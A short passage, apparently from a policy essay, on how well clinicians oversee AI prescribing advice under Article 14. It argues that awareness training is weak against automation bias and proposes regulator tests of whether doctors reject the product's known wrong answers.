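The prescribing experiment with forewarned students suggests that awareness alone is a weak safeguard. Case-by-case warnings like those Qazi and colleagues tested may work better. Article 14 would allow either approach.

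It also sets no minimum for how many errors the overseers must catch. A developer can provide a clear display, a training course and a button for rejecting the advice without showing that doctors reject it when it is wrong. Before approving a product, regulators could ask for a test in which clinicians judge cases the product is known to have gotten wrong, and measure how often they keep a correct answer.
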